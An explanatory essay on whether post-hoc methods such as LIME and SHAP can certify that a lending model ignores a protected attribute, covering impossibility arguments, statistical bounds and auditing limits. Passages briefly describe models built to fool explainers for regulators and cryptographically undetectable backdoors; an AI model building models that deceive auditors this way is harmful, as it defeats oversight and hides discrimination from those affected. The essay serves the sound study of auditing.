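# Can post-hoc explanations certify a property of a model known only through its inputs and outputs?

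## What does it mean to explain, or to certify, a model seen only from outside?

Post-hoc explanation methods use a separate procedure to describe how a trained machine-learning model behaves. The two best known, LIME and SHAP, send the model inputs and analyze its outputs without using its code or parameters. For each output, they give every input feature a number, called a *feature attribution*, that estimates how much the feature contributed.

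Developers use these methods to find faults in their own models, and a bank has proposed using one to generate the reasons it must give to people it turns down. A regulator might go further and treat an explanation as evidence that a model does not discriminate. This use demands much more of the explanation, and a specific model and rule help show how much more.

### A lender and its rule

Suppose a lender uses a model $f$ that reads an application and returns 1 (approve) or 0 (reject). The application $x$ is a list of features such as income, past defaults, loan amount and years in the current job. One of them, $x_j$, is a *protected attribute*, a feature such as race or sex that the model must not use. The lender wants to show that changing the protected attribute alone never changes a decision.

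Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, a paper on proving fairness properties of neural networks, give this property an exact form. A model is individually fair on a domain $X$ of possible inputs if

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X \text{ that differ only in } x_j .$$

They also define a version for a single applicant, which is much easier to check than the version for the whole domain. A *query* is one input sent to the model, together with the answer it returns. If the attribute has two values, the single-applicant version takes only two queries, one with the original application and one with the attribute flipped. The whole-domain version covers every application that anyone could fill in.

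Checking every case is sometimes manageable. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy hiring model that reads an interview score from 1 to 5, a gender, and between 0 and 5 years of experience. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. One pair breaks the rule, because a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience gets a positive decision and the otherwise identical man does not. But a form with twenty features besides gender, each taking ten values, has $10^{20}$ such pairs, and checking them at a million pairs a second would take about three million years.

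The rule is narrow, since a model that ignores the race column but relies heavily on postcode satisfies it, however closely postcode tracks race. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that it is also a worst-case rule, so one bad pair is enough to break it, whereas measures of group fairness compare averages, such as the approval rates of two groups. An auditor with other concerns might well want a different rule, but this one has the advantage that everybody can agree on what would violate it.

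### Who can see what

How an auditor might check the rule depends on what the auditor can see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow terms from security and software testing to describe levels of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. With *white-box* access, an auditor can examine the whole system, including its parameters and internal computations, and can retrain the model on new data. *Grey-box* access covers the many levels in between. For example, an auditor might see the activity of some inner neurons or the probabilities behind an answer. Casper and colleagues add *outside-the-box* access for material about the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

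"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but no access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would classify most of this as outside-the-box access.

In practice, an investigator's access to a model depends on where they work. Outside researchers usually have black-box access, while a company's internal teams may have white-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The forensics paper uses an external regulator as its standard example of a black-box investigator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even at the leading AI companies, outsiders often get only black-box access, and they get it at the developer's discretion.

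Designers of explanation methods had their own reasons for choosing the lowest level. A method that needs only queries is *model-agnostic*, meaning it works on any kind of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that this frees developers to use whatever model is most accurate. Developers can also replace the model later without teaching its users a new style of explanation, and compare two very different models using the same kind of explanation. Another reason is commercial. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list trade secrets among companies' interests in not disclosing their algorithms, and propose a kind of explanation that does not require revealing those secrets.

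None of these is a reason to expect proof. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

### LIME

The same three researchers made this approach popular with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which they introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). A complicated decision boundary can look nearly straight from close up, so LIME fits a simple model around one input at a time. It explains why the lender rejected a particular applicant in four steps.

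1. **Perturb.** Generate thousands of artificial variants of the application. For text, LIME removes words at random. For a table of numbers, one common recipe adds random noise to each value.
2. **Query.** Send every variant $z$ to the model and record the answer $f(z)$.
3. **Weight.** Give each variant a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the real application and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Near variants count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing.
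4. **Fit.** Find the linear model, using only a handful of features, that best reproduces the weighted answers. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $g$ is the *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex model $f$, and $G$ is the set of surrogates from which $g$ is chosen. The vector $z'$ is a simplified description of the variant $z$ (for instance, which words it still contains). $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises surrogates too complicated for a person to read.

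Using LIME with 5,000 variants of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, though a large image classifier took about ten minutes. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, at most ten for any input, and it recovered more than 90% of those features.

In their most famous experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

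This is good evidence that explanations help people notice a fault, but the experiment did not test whether they can show that a fault is absent. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a model can be so irregular, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate approximates it well. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the perturbed samples and reporting the result to the user.

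### SHAP

LIME's users must choose the distance, width and penalty by their own judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned to game theory for a less arbitrary method. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

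Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to a group of features already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly that group comes before $i$. A SHAP score is thus the average change in output from adding a feature, taken over all possible orders.

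A very small lender makes this concrete. Suppose the model approves (1) only if income is high and there is no past default, and rejects (0) otherwise. The applicant meets both conditions, and the point of comparison is a baseline applicant who meets neither. With nothing known, the output is 0. With only the high income known, it is still 0, and the same goes for the clean record alone. With both known it is 1. If income arrives first it adds nothing, and if it arrives second it adds 1, so its score is

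$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5,$$

and the clean record gets 0.5 by the same arithmetic. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. Now add a protected attribute that this model ignores. It changes nothing in any order of arrival, so it scores exactly 0, and the other two keep their halves.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and a base value must add up to the model's output (*local accuracy*). Features missing from the input must score zero (*missingness*). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, that feature's score must not fall (*consistency*). The theorem determines how to divide the output for a given $v$, but not which $v$ to use.

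That gap matters because most models cannot accept an application with the income left blank. Somebody has to decide what "unknown" means. SHAP's official documentation describes the usual answer: replace the missing feature with values from a *background dataset*, a sample of other inputs, and see what the model returns. Formally, with $X'$ drawn from the background data and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$,

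$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, which would fill in the missing income with values plausible given the rest of the applicant's form. They simplified it by assuming the features are independent. Features in real loan data are not independent, so the two versions can produce different scores for the same decision. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind and that users should report them along with the scores.

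There is also a problem of scale. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets. *Kernel SHAP*, the version that needs only queries, gets round this by sampling subsets and running a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. The difference lies in the weights. A subset with $|z'|$ known features gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} ,$$

which is infinite for the empty set and the full set. The infinite weights force the fitted line to match the model exactly at those two points. With these weights, as Lundberg and Lee showed, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. For thirty features the software's default is 2,108 evaluations per explanation.

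The small lender example shows what the weights do. Its four combinations of known and unknown features have outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. An ordinary regression that weights all four equally gives each feature 0.5 but needs an intercept of −0.25, so it predicts 0.75 for an applicant whose true output is 1. Kernel SHAP's weights fix the intercept at 0 and the total at 1, so the two features' values of 0.5 add up to the true output.

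### Rules and near misses

Attribution scores are not the only kind of post-hoc explanation. Two others take the form of statements that a person could check.

An *anchor* is an if-then rule that nearly fixes the model's answer. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a model on data from the Lending Club website to predict which loans would go bad. One anchor they found was that a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan", almost regardless of the rest of the application. For a rule to qualify, the model must give the same answer at least a fraction $\tau$ of the time (they used 0.95) on artificial applications that satisfy the rule, and the search must establish this with probability at least $1-\delta$. Among rules that qualify, they prefer the one with the largest coverage, meaning the share of inputs it applies to.

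This is a guarantee, and more than LIME offers. But up to one in twenty artificial applications can still get a different answer, and the rule does not identify the feature responsible for these exceptions, which could be race.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have altered the outcome. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Finding such an explanation means searching for the input closest to the real one that produces the desired output. Wachter and colleagues ran this search with the optimisation methods that train neural networks, which use a model's internals. The lender therefore computes the explanation with access to internals that the applicant cannot see.

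They tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, using data known to produce bias against black students. For each of five students, they asked what changes would have led to an average predicted score. The changes for the two black students included being white, while those for the three white students involved only the test score.

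Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the model depends on race, because the search minimizes the size of the change and would leave race alone if it made no difference. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that the model ignores race, only that some other change was enough to alter the output. The same network produced both kinds of counterfactual.

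### Fitting, rarely failing, never failing

Suppose an auditor runs LIME on one applicant rejected by the original lender, and the coefficient for race, the protected attribute, is close to zero. Concluding from this that the model doesn't use race involves three claims that are easy to conflate but need quite different support.

LIME has measured how well the surrogate imitates the model near this applicant. This is called *fidelity*, meaning how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's own over a stated set of inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several ways of scoring whether an explanation reflects its model. One checks whether the attributions predict how the output changes when the input is perturbed. Another keeps only the features that the explanation picked out and checks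 whether the prediction survives, and a third deletes those features and checks whether it collapses. The paper proves that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Even a claim of "high fidelity" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the inputs used.

A claim about how often the model breaks the rule has another shape. Write $x^{\text{flip}}$ for the application $x$ with the protected attribute changed, and let $P$ be the distribution of applications the lender receives. A *statistical bound* states, at some level of confidence such as 95%, that

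$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\bigl[f(x) \neq f(x^{\text{flip}})\bigr] \le \varepsilon .$$

An auditor needs no explanation of the model to bound how often flipping the attribute changes a decision. The auditor draws applications at random from $P$, flips the attribute in each, and counts the decisions that change. The bound holds for $P$, so it may no longer apply if the lender starts advertising in a new region and attracts different applicants.

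A *certificate* is a proof that the property holds for every input in a stated domain. For the lender, that means $f(x) = f(x^{\text{flip}})$ for all $x$ in $X$, with no distribution or confidence level involved. Queries cannot prove this if they leave even one pair untried, unless something else is known about the model. For this reason, Kim and colleagues reject testing as a way to certify a model, and their tool uses the network's weights. It returns "certified" when it can prove that the rule holds throughout a region, "falsified" when it can prove that flipping the attribute changes every decision there, and "undecided" otherwise. In the undecided case, it also computes the share of the domain it has proved fair, for example at least 80%. This share is not a statistical bound, because it is computed without sampling and counts possible applications rather than likely ones.

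One of the three claims can be true of a model while another is false. Suppose the lender's model obeys the rule except when someone asks for exactly £7,313, in which case it rejects one group and not the other. LIME's surrogate might fit closely around a typical applicant, but that wouldn't establish the rule. A random sample would probably contain no violation, and the resulting bound would be true even though the certificate would be false. A second model might never read the protected attribute but have a very jagged boundary in income and loan amount. Its certificate is true, so the rule holds even if a linear surrogate fits the model badly almost everywhere, and the poor fit doesn't count against the rule.

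People who use explanations rarely say which of these claims they are relying on, but the setting often makes it clear. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Those reasons concern one decision, so fidelity at one input is the right standard. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposal to choose the reasons by a form of Shapley score.

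Researchers who study discrimination in lending tend to want something broader. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes two such studies of American mortgage data. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) averaged Shapley scores over many applications to judge how far different models relied on race. Babaei and colleagues (2025) then found that race could have little influence in the full sample but a great deal among applications for large loans. An average of attribution scores establishes less than a failure rate does, let alone a certificate, and in this case it hid the applicants for whom race mattered most.

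*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) examines the most demanding use of explanations. In its setting, a company must give regulators and customers black-box access to a model that makes decisions about credit or bail. The regulators and customers run LIME or SHAP on the model themselves and approve it only if they find no bias. They therefore treat the absence of warning signs in some explanations as a statement about the model's behaviour in general. The paper attacks this use with models built to mislead both methods.

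Their regulator can at least run the explainer itself. An auditor who does this picks the applicants, the background data and the number of queries, and can follow up an odd score by flipping the attribute and querying the model again. An auditor who receives the provider's explanation has only what the provider chose to compute, perhaps with a background dataset that nobody outside has seen. Shanklin and colleagues raise the legal concern that, where several explanations are defensible, a provider can select one that is hard to contest. Applicants who get an adverse action notice must also rely on the provider's explanation, since they cannot recompute a Shapley score from a letter. A counterfactual is slightly more useful to them, because someone told that £45,000 would have been enough could test the statement with a single query if the lender allowed a second application with nothing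 else changed.

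## What can queries alone prove about a model?

Suppose now that the lender gives an auditor full black-box access and doesn't cheat. The auditor may use LIME, SHAP or any other method, including one not yet invented, and may choose each query after seeing the answers to the previous ones. Even then, no explanation can certify that the protected attribute never changes a decision, unless the auditor has tried every possible pair of applications or already knows something about the model.

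### Two models, one explanation

The argument rests on the fact that a black-box explainer works only from the model's answers.

1. Run the explainer on a model $f$ that obeys the rule. It sends the inputs $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and computes an explanation from the answers.
2. Pick an application $x^*$ that is not among those inputs. Define a second model $g$ that agrees with $f$ everywhere except at $x^*$, where it gives the opposite answer.
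3. The model $g$ breaks the rule. Since $f$ obeys it, $f$ gives the same answer to $x^*$ and to its twin with the protected attribute flipped. The change reverses one of those answers and leaves the other alone.
4. Run the same explainer on $g$, with the same settings and random numbers. The first query is the same as before, because no answers have come in yet. If the explainer didn't query $x^*$ the first time, $g$ gives the same first answer as $f$, which leads to the same second query, and so on to the last. The two explanations are identical to the last decimal.

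An explanation cannot prove that a model obeys a rule if the same explanation also fits a model that breaks the rule. This applies to explanations in any format, including Shapley scores, if-then rules and written reports.

The number of places to hide $x^*$ doubles with each yes/no question added to the form. Thirty such questions, one of them the protected attribute, allow $2^{30}$ = 1,073,741,824 profiles. A million queries cover 0.093% of them. "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, used 5,000 variants for one explanation, which would cover about 0.0005%.

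Step 2 picks $x^*$ after the queries are in, but the same result holds if $x^*$ is chosen first, even when the explainer picks its queries at random, as many do. With a million queries, the probabilities that the explainer queries each profile add up to at most a million. There are 1.07 billion profiles, so at least one has a 0.093% chance or less of being queried. If the two models differ only on that profile, the explainer misses the difference more than 99.9% of the time.

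Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers two models that differ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, where earlier answers give no hint of which inputs those are. An evaluator who makes $m$ queries finds one of them with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. If the models differ on one input in $2^{30}$, a million queries find it with probability at most 0.093%. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some deliberately altered models cannot feasibly be told from clean ones by querying.

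### What tests can refute and what they can verify

Software testers knew about this kind of limit long before machine learning. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) worked out when this holds and found that the remark is only partly true.

In the simplest version of their theory, a system is a set of *behaviours*, each an input paired with an output that the system might give. A test reveals some of these behaviours. Two kinds of requirement then matter:

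- A *prohibition* forbids behaviours. If a system satisfies a prohibition, it still does after losing some of its behaviours.
- An *obligation* demands behaviours. If a system satisfies an obligation, it still does after gaining more of them.

The lender's rule is a prohibition because it forbids any pair of behaviours in which otherwise identical applicants get different decisions, and removing behaviours can't create such a pair. An example of an obligation is a rule that the system must be able to refer an application to a human loan officer.

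Torabi Dashti and Basin proved that any requirement that tests can refute is a prohibition, and any that tests can verify is an obligation. No requirement is both, apart from trivial ones that every system satisfies or none does. The lender's rule is a prohibition, so tests can refute it but not verify it. Tests can verify the obligation but not refute it, because a single referral proves that the system can refer applications, while a thousand applications without one don't prove that it can't.

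The proof relies on an imaginary "chaos" system capable of every behaviour. This system could have produced anything a tester observes, so the tester can never rule it out. It violates every non-trivial prohibition, so no set of observations can verify that a system obeys one. It also satisfies every non-trivial obligation, so no set of observations can show that a system fails to meet one.

This corrects Dijkstra in two ways. First, if a bug is a missing behaviour, such as a feature that the developers forgot to build, tests can show that the bug is absent but not that it is present, which is the reverse of what he said. Second, Torabi Dashti and Basin give a different reason for the limit on prohibitions. Dijkstra argued that programs have too many inputs to try. For them, the limit would remain even after infinitely many tests, because a system that has given one answer to an input might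 give another next time.

Most everyday testing avoids this problem by assuming that the system is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same output. Torabi Dashti and Basin compare a coffee machine with a slot machine. People who put a coin in the coffee machine and get no coffee conclude that it is broken, because they expect it to behave the same way every time. They wouldn't conclude from one losing spin that a slot machine can't pay out. But determinism is also a prohibition (no input may have two outputs), so tests cannot verify it. The tester has to establish it some other way, for example by reading the code, or report it as an untested assumption.

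### When a difference shows an influence

Concluding from queries that a model violates a rule against using a protected attribute seems much safer than concluding that it complies. If the model is deterministic, two applications that differ only in that attribute but get different decisions prove a violation. But if the model makes some decisions at random, the two could get different decisions even though the attribute had no influence on either.

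*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) showed that the problem exists even without randomness. The paper examines how outsiders can find out whether websites use particular facts about visitors, for instance to choose advertisements. Outsiders cannot restart Google's advertising system between queries, and each query may change how the system treats the next.

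They proved that any black-box analysis that ever reports an influence is *unsound*, meaning that its report is false for some system. The proof is another two-model argument. Suppose the analysis reports an influence for one system. A second system could play back the first system's outputs in the same order, whatever anyone enters. The investigator would see exactly the same thing and report an influence again, even though no input influences the second system's outputs. They proved a matching theorem for reports of no influence.

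Two queries can prove a violation if the model is deterministic and earlier queries don't affect later answers. Writing the model as a fixed function $f$ assumes both. Determinism alone isn't enough, because the lender's system could approve every odd-numbered application and reject every even-numbered one. An auditor who submitted an application, then the same application with the protected attribute flipped, would see an approval followed by a rejection and might well report discrimination, even though the system ignores that attribute.

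When nobody can vouch for those assumptions, Tschantz and colleagues recommend a controlled experiment of the kind used in medicine. The investigator prepares many comparable units, assigns the treatment to them at random, and treats them identically in every other way. In their studies, the units were separate browser sessions, each with a scripted browsing history, and the outcome was the ads each session received.

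To test the lender, the auditor could submit twenty applications that are identical except for the protected attribute, ten with each value, in random order. Suppose the system approves all ten of one group and rejects all ten of the other. If the attribute had no influence, the system would have made the same sequence of decisions regardless of how the auditor ordered the applications. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten positions get the first value, and only one of them matches the ten approvals. The odd-even system would therefore produce this result with probability 1/184,756, or about 0.0005%.

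This is a *permutation test*. In general, let $\vec y$ be the list of $n$ outcomes, ordered by treatment group, and let $s(\vec y)$ measure the difference between the groups. The test shuffles the outcomes in every possible way $\pi$ and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} I\bigl[s(\vec y) \le s(\pi(\vec y))\bigr],$$

where $I[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of shuffles that separate the groups at least as sharply as the real assignment did. A small value makes "no influence" an implausible explanation, though not an impossible one.

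Tschantz and colleagues chose this test because it doesn't require independent units, and theirs were not independent. In one trial, browsers that ran alone received 37 different advertisements, while browsers that ran alongside seven others received 25. Random assignment does matter, though. Sweeney found that Google searches for characteristically black first names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for characteristically white ones. She ran the searches over a month without reporting how she had allocated the names, and Google's behaviour could have changed in that time. Tschantz and colleagues had no reason to think that such a change explained her result, but they had to assume random allocation to analyse it.

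An experiment can also show that data influence a system without showing which part of the system is responsible. If Google passes a visitor's data to an advertiser who then changes a bid, the data affect the combined system even if Google's own software does not use them. The same could be true of a lender that consults an outside credit-scoring service. Tschantz and colleagues left the task of showing that there is no influence to future work.

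### What a counterexample is worth

From here on, suppose that the lender's model is a fixed function. If it returns only approvals and rejections, one bad pair refutes the rule and the question is closed. If it returns a score between 0 and 1, the auditor might instead want to know the largest change that flipping the attribute can cause. Any pair the auditor has tried, with $x_0$ as the original application, gives a bound in one direction:

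$$\max_{x \in X} \bigl|f(x) - f(x^{\text{flip}})\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|f(x_0) - f(x_0^{\text{flip}})\bigr| .$$

A pair whose scores differ by 0.3 proves that the worst-case difference is at least 0.3. Further searching can raise that lower bound but can't prove that the worst case is below 1, because an untried pair could differ by any amount up to 1.

This one-sided evidence can still be very useful. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how many faults an AI auditor could find by querying alone. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, some to predict whether a patient would die and others to predict whether a patient would either die or need care from others. They also made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor,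 and the rest had an implausible jump in predicted risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only predictions.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

These results are impressive, but the flaws were large, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. Each flaw also changed the predictions for at least 1% of the patients, so it was much easier to find than a reversal at a single profile out of a billion. The auditor also wrote a surrogate for each model, and on average the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. Changing a model's answer for one rare profile would barely change that figure.

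The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Across all the models, Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of these failed a test against the model's average behaviour. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to pass the test, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. False alarms are manageable because anyone with query access can check a reported fault, but there is no comparable check for a report that a model has no faults.

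### What a random sample can bound

An auditor needs a random sample of real applications to put a statistical bound on how often the rule fails. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 independently and finds, using 6,000 queries, that flipping the protected attribute changes no decision.

If flipping the attribute changes the decision for a share $p$ of applications, the chance that all $n$ draws pass is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a spotless sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

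$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 3{,}000$, this gives 0.0998%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Srivastava does the same calculation in reverse and finds that 2,996 random queries are enough for a 95% chance of hitting a behaviour that occurs on 0.1% of inputs, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

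Medical researchers use the same shortcut, the "rule of three", when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine trial results, recommends it for samples of more than 30. It also warns that seeing no cases does not prove that the treatment never causes the effect.

The number of draws needed for the bound doesn't depend on the model, which is a major advantage. Three thousand are enough whether the form has 30 questions or 3,000, and whether the model is a scorecard or a huge neural network. But a lender with 200,000 applications a year could still break the rule for almost 200 of them without contradicting the bound, and all of those could come from one small community. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million draws, and only a sample that covers every case could bring it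 to zero.

Srivastava quantifies how far off an estimate can be once the mix of applications changes. Suppose that a model behaves badly only on a type of input that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution but at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs in real use. The evaluator cannot sample from real use, and has to estimate the average loss there from $m$ random test queries. If $L$ is the gap in average loss between the bad inputs and the rest, then for either this model or a safe one, the expected error of the estimate is at least

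$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

Suppose the lender breaks the rule for every applicant from one region. That region supplies one in 10,000 applications during the audit and 30% of them after an advertising campaign. Counting each violation as a loss of 1 gives $L = 1$. After 1,000 test queries, the formula gives an expected error of at least 6.8 percentage points, whatever method the auditor uses. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no violations, even though the true failure rate after the campaign is 30%.

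An explainer's own queries cannot replace a random sample of real applicants. LIME's variants are artificial applications clustered around one real application, so finding no failures among them does not establish how often the model fails on real applicants. Choosing queries more cleverly is also unlikely to beat random sampling. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied audits of properties such as demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups. The paper shows that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no manipulation-proof audit strategy can outperform random sampling.

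### When queries are enough

The two-model argument needs an untried input at step 2, so it fails if the auditor has tried every input. The toy hiring model with 60 possible applicants takes 60 queries to check completely. The form with 30 yes/no questions would take only 18 minutes at a million queries a second, if the lender allowed it. Longer forms soon make a complete check infeasible. A complete check also works only if the model is fixed and deterministic, since otherwise each answer describes the model only at the moment when the auditor asked.

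Step 2 also fails if the auditor knows what kind of model the lender uses, because the altered model $g$ may not be of that kind. Suppose the model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves any total above a threshold. Reversing its answer at a single point surrounded by real applications would generally produce a model that isn't linear. The auditor can then rule out $g$ without querying $x^*$.

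Knowing a model's class makes some explanations far more informative. In a linear model with numerical features, the shortest path from a rejected application to an approval runs at right angles to the decision boundary, so the closest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If it leaves the protected attribute unchanged, that attribute's weight is zero. The same observation proved nothing about the law-school network, whose counterfactuals changed race for some students and not for others. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) presents algorithms with guarantees for checking how sensitive linear classifiers and decision trees are to a feature, and reports that counterfactual explanations are extremely helpful for the task.

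*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) applies the idea to approval rates. It assumes that the auditor knows the class of possible models but not which one the company uses. An estimate is *manipulation-proof* to within $\epsilon$ if every model in the class that agrees with the answers so far has a true value within $\epsilon$ of it. The smaller the class, the fewer models remain after each answer. High-capacity models, which are common in practice, form large classes, and Godinot's experiments show that they are particularly hard to audit robustly. In every case, somebody must establish the class by means other than queries, because some model outside it will always fit the answers.

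### Does this make post-hoc explanation structurally incapable?

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, uses arguments like these to conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness." It presents this sweeping conclusion as a consequence of its Proposition 1, which differs from the two-model argument and is weaker than it appears.

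Popoola and Sheppard define fairness for explanations rather than decisions. They call an explanation method fair for a given model if, among people who are alike in every relevant feature, the distribution of explanations is the same for each protected group. For example, two applicants might both get loans, while the explanation for one puts much more weight on debt. The model's decisions could still follow the lender's rule perfectly.

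According to Proposition 1, for any post-hoc method that relies only on inputs and outputs, there are two models, one with fair explanations and one with unfair explanations, to which the method assigns identical distributions of explanations. This is false for a method that gives everybody the same explanation. Such a method is fair for all models by this definition, so no model has unfair explanations.

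The word "identical" is ambiguous. If each applicant gets the same explanation under both models, then both models are fair or both are unfair, because the definition of fairness depends only on the explanations and the population. If only the overall mix of explanations is the same, the models can differ in fairness, but an auditor could tell them apart by looking at who received which explanation.

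The proof sketch supports the narrower claim that a model can behave like an unfair one on real applications and like a fair one on the auditor's queries, but only if the two sets of inputs are separable. An auditor who queries a random sample of real applications removes the separation, because the model cannot give both the fair and the unfair answer to the same input. Methods that query artificial applications are more vulnerable to this kind of deception.

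Popoola and Sheppard also argue that unfairness is hard to detect because each person in real data has only one value of the protected attribute. That is a serious obstacle to learning how race affects income or education, but an auditor with black-box access can still learn how a model's decision responds to the race field by changing the field and querying again.

They end by describing an audit as a "lower bound on procedural fairness", which seems backwards. Each violation an auditor finds shows that the model is at least that unfair, so it is a lower bound on *un*fairness. An audit that finds no violations gives a lower bound on fairness only if the auditor sampled at random, and that bound applies to the average case at a stated confidence. They are still right that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model follows the lender's rule when the model is unrestricted and some pairs remain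 untried, but this follows from the two-model argument, not from Proposition 1.

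## What do LIME and SHAP scores establish when nobody is cheating?

The two-model argument relies on inputs that nobody has tried. LIME and SHAP have another weakness that more queries cannot fix. They reduce a model's behaviour to one number per feature, and models that behave very differently can have the same numbers, even when the provider is honest and the software computes every score exactly.

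### One score, two slopes

Suppose a lender's model turns income into a credit rating and uses nothing else. Income is on a scale where the baseline applicant has 0 and the real applicant has 1. Two candidates for the model are

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2 .$$

Both models rate the baseline applicant 0 and the real applicant 1. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the difference between those two ratings, so income scores 1 under either model. But the slope at the applicant's income is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so a small pay rise would raise the applicant's rating under $f$ and lower it under $g$.

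*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. Let $\Phi_j$ be the score of feature $j$ at the input $x$, and let $X$ be a random input from the baseline data.

- A method is *complete* if it has what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with the average output on the baseline data as the base value: $\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
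- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions $f_j(x_j)$, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

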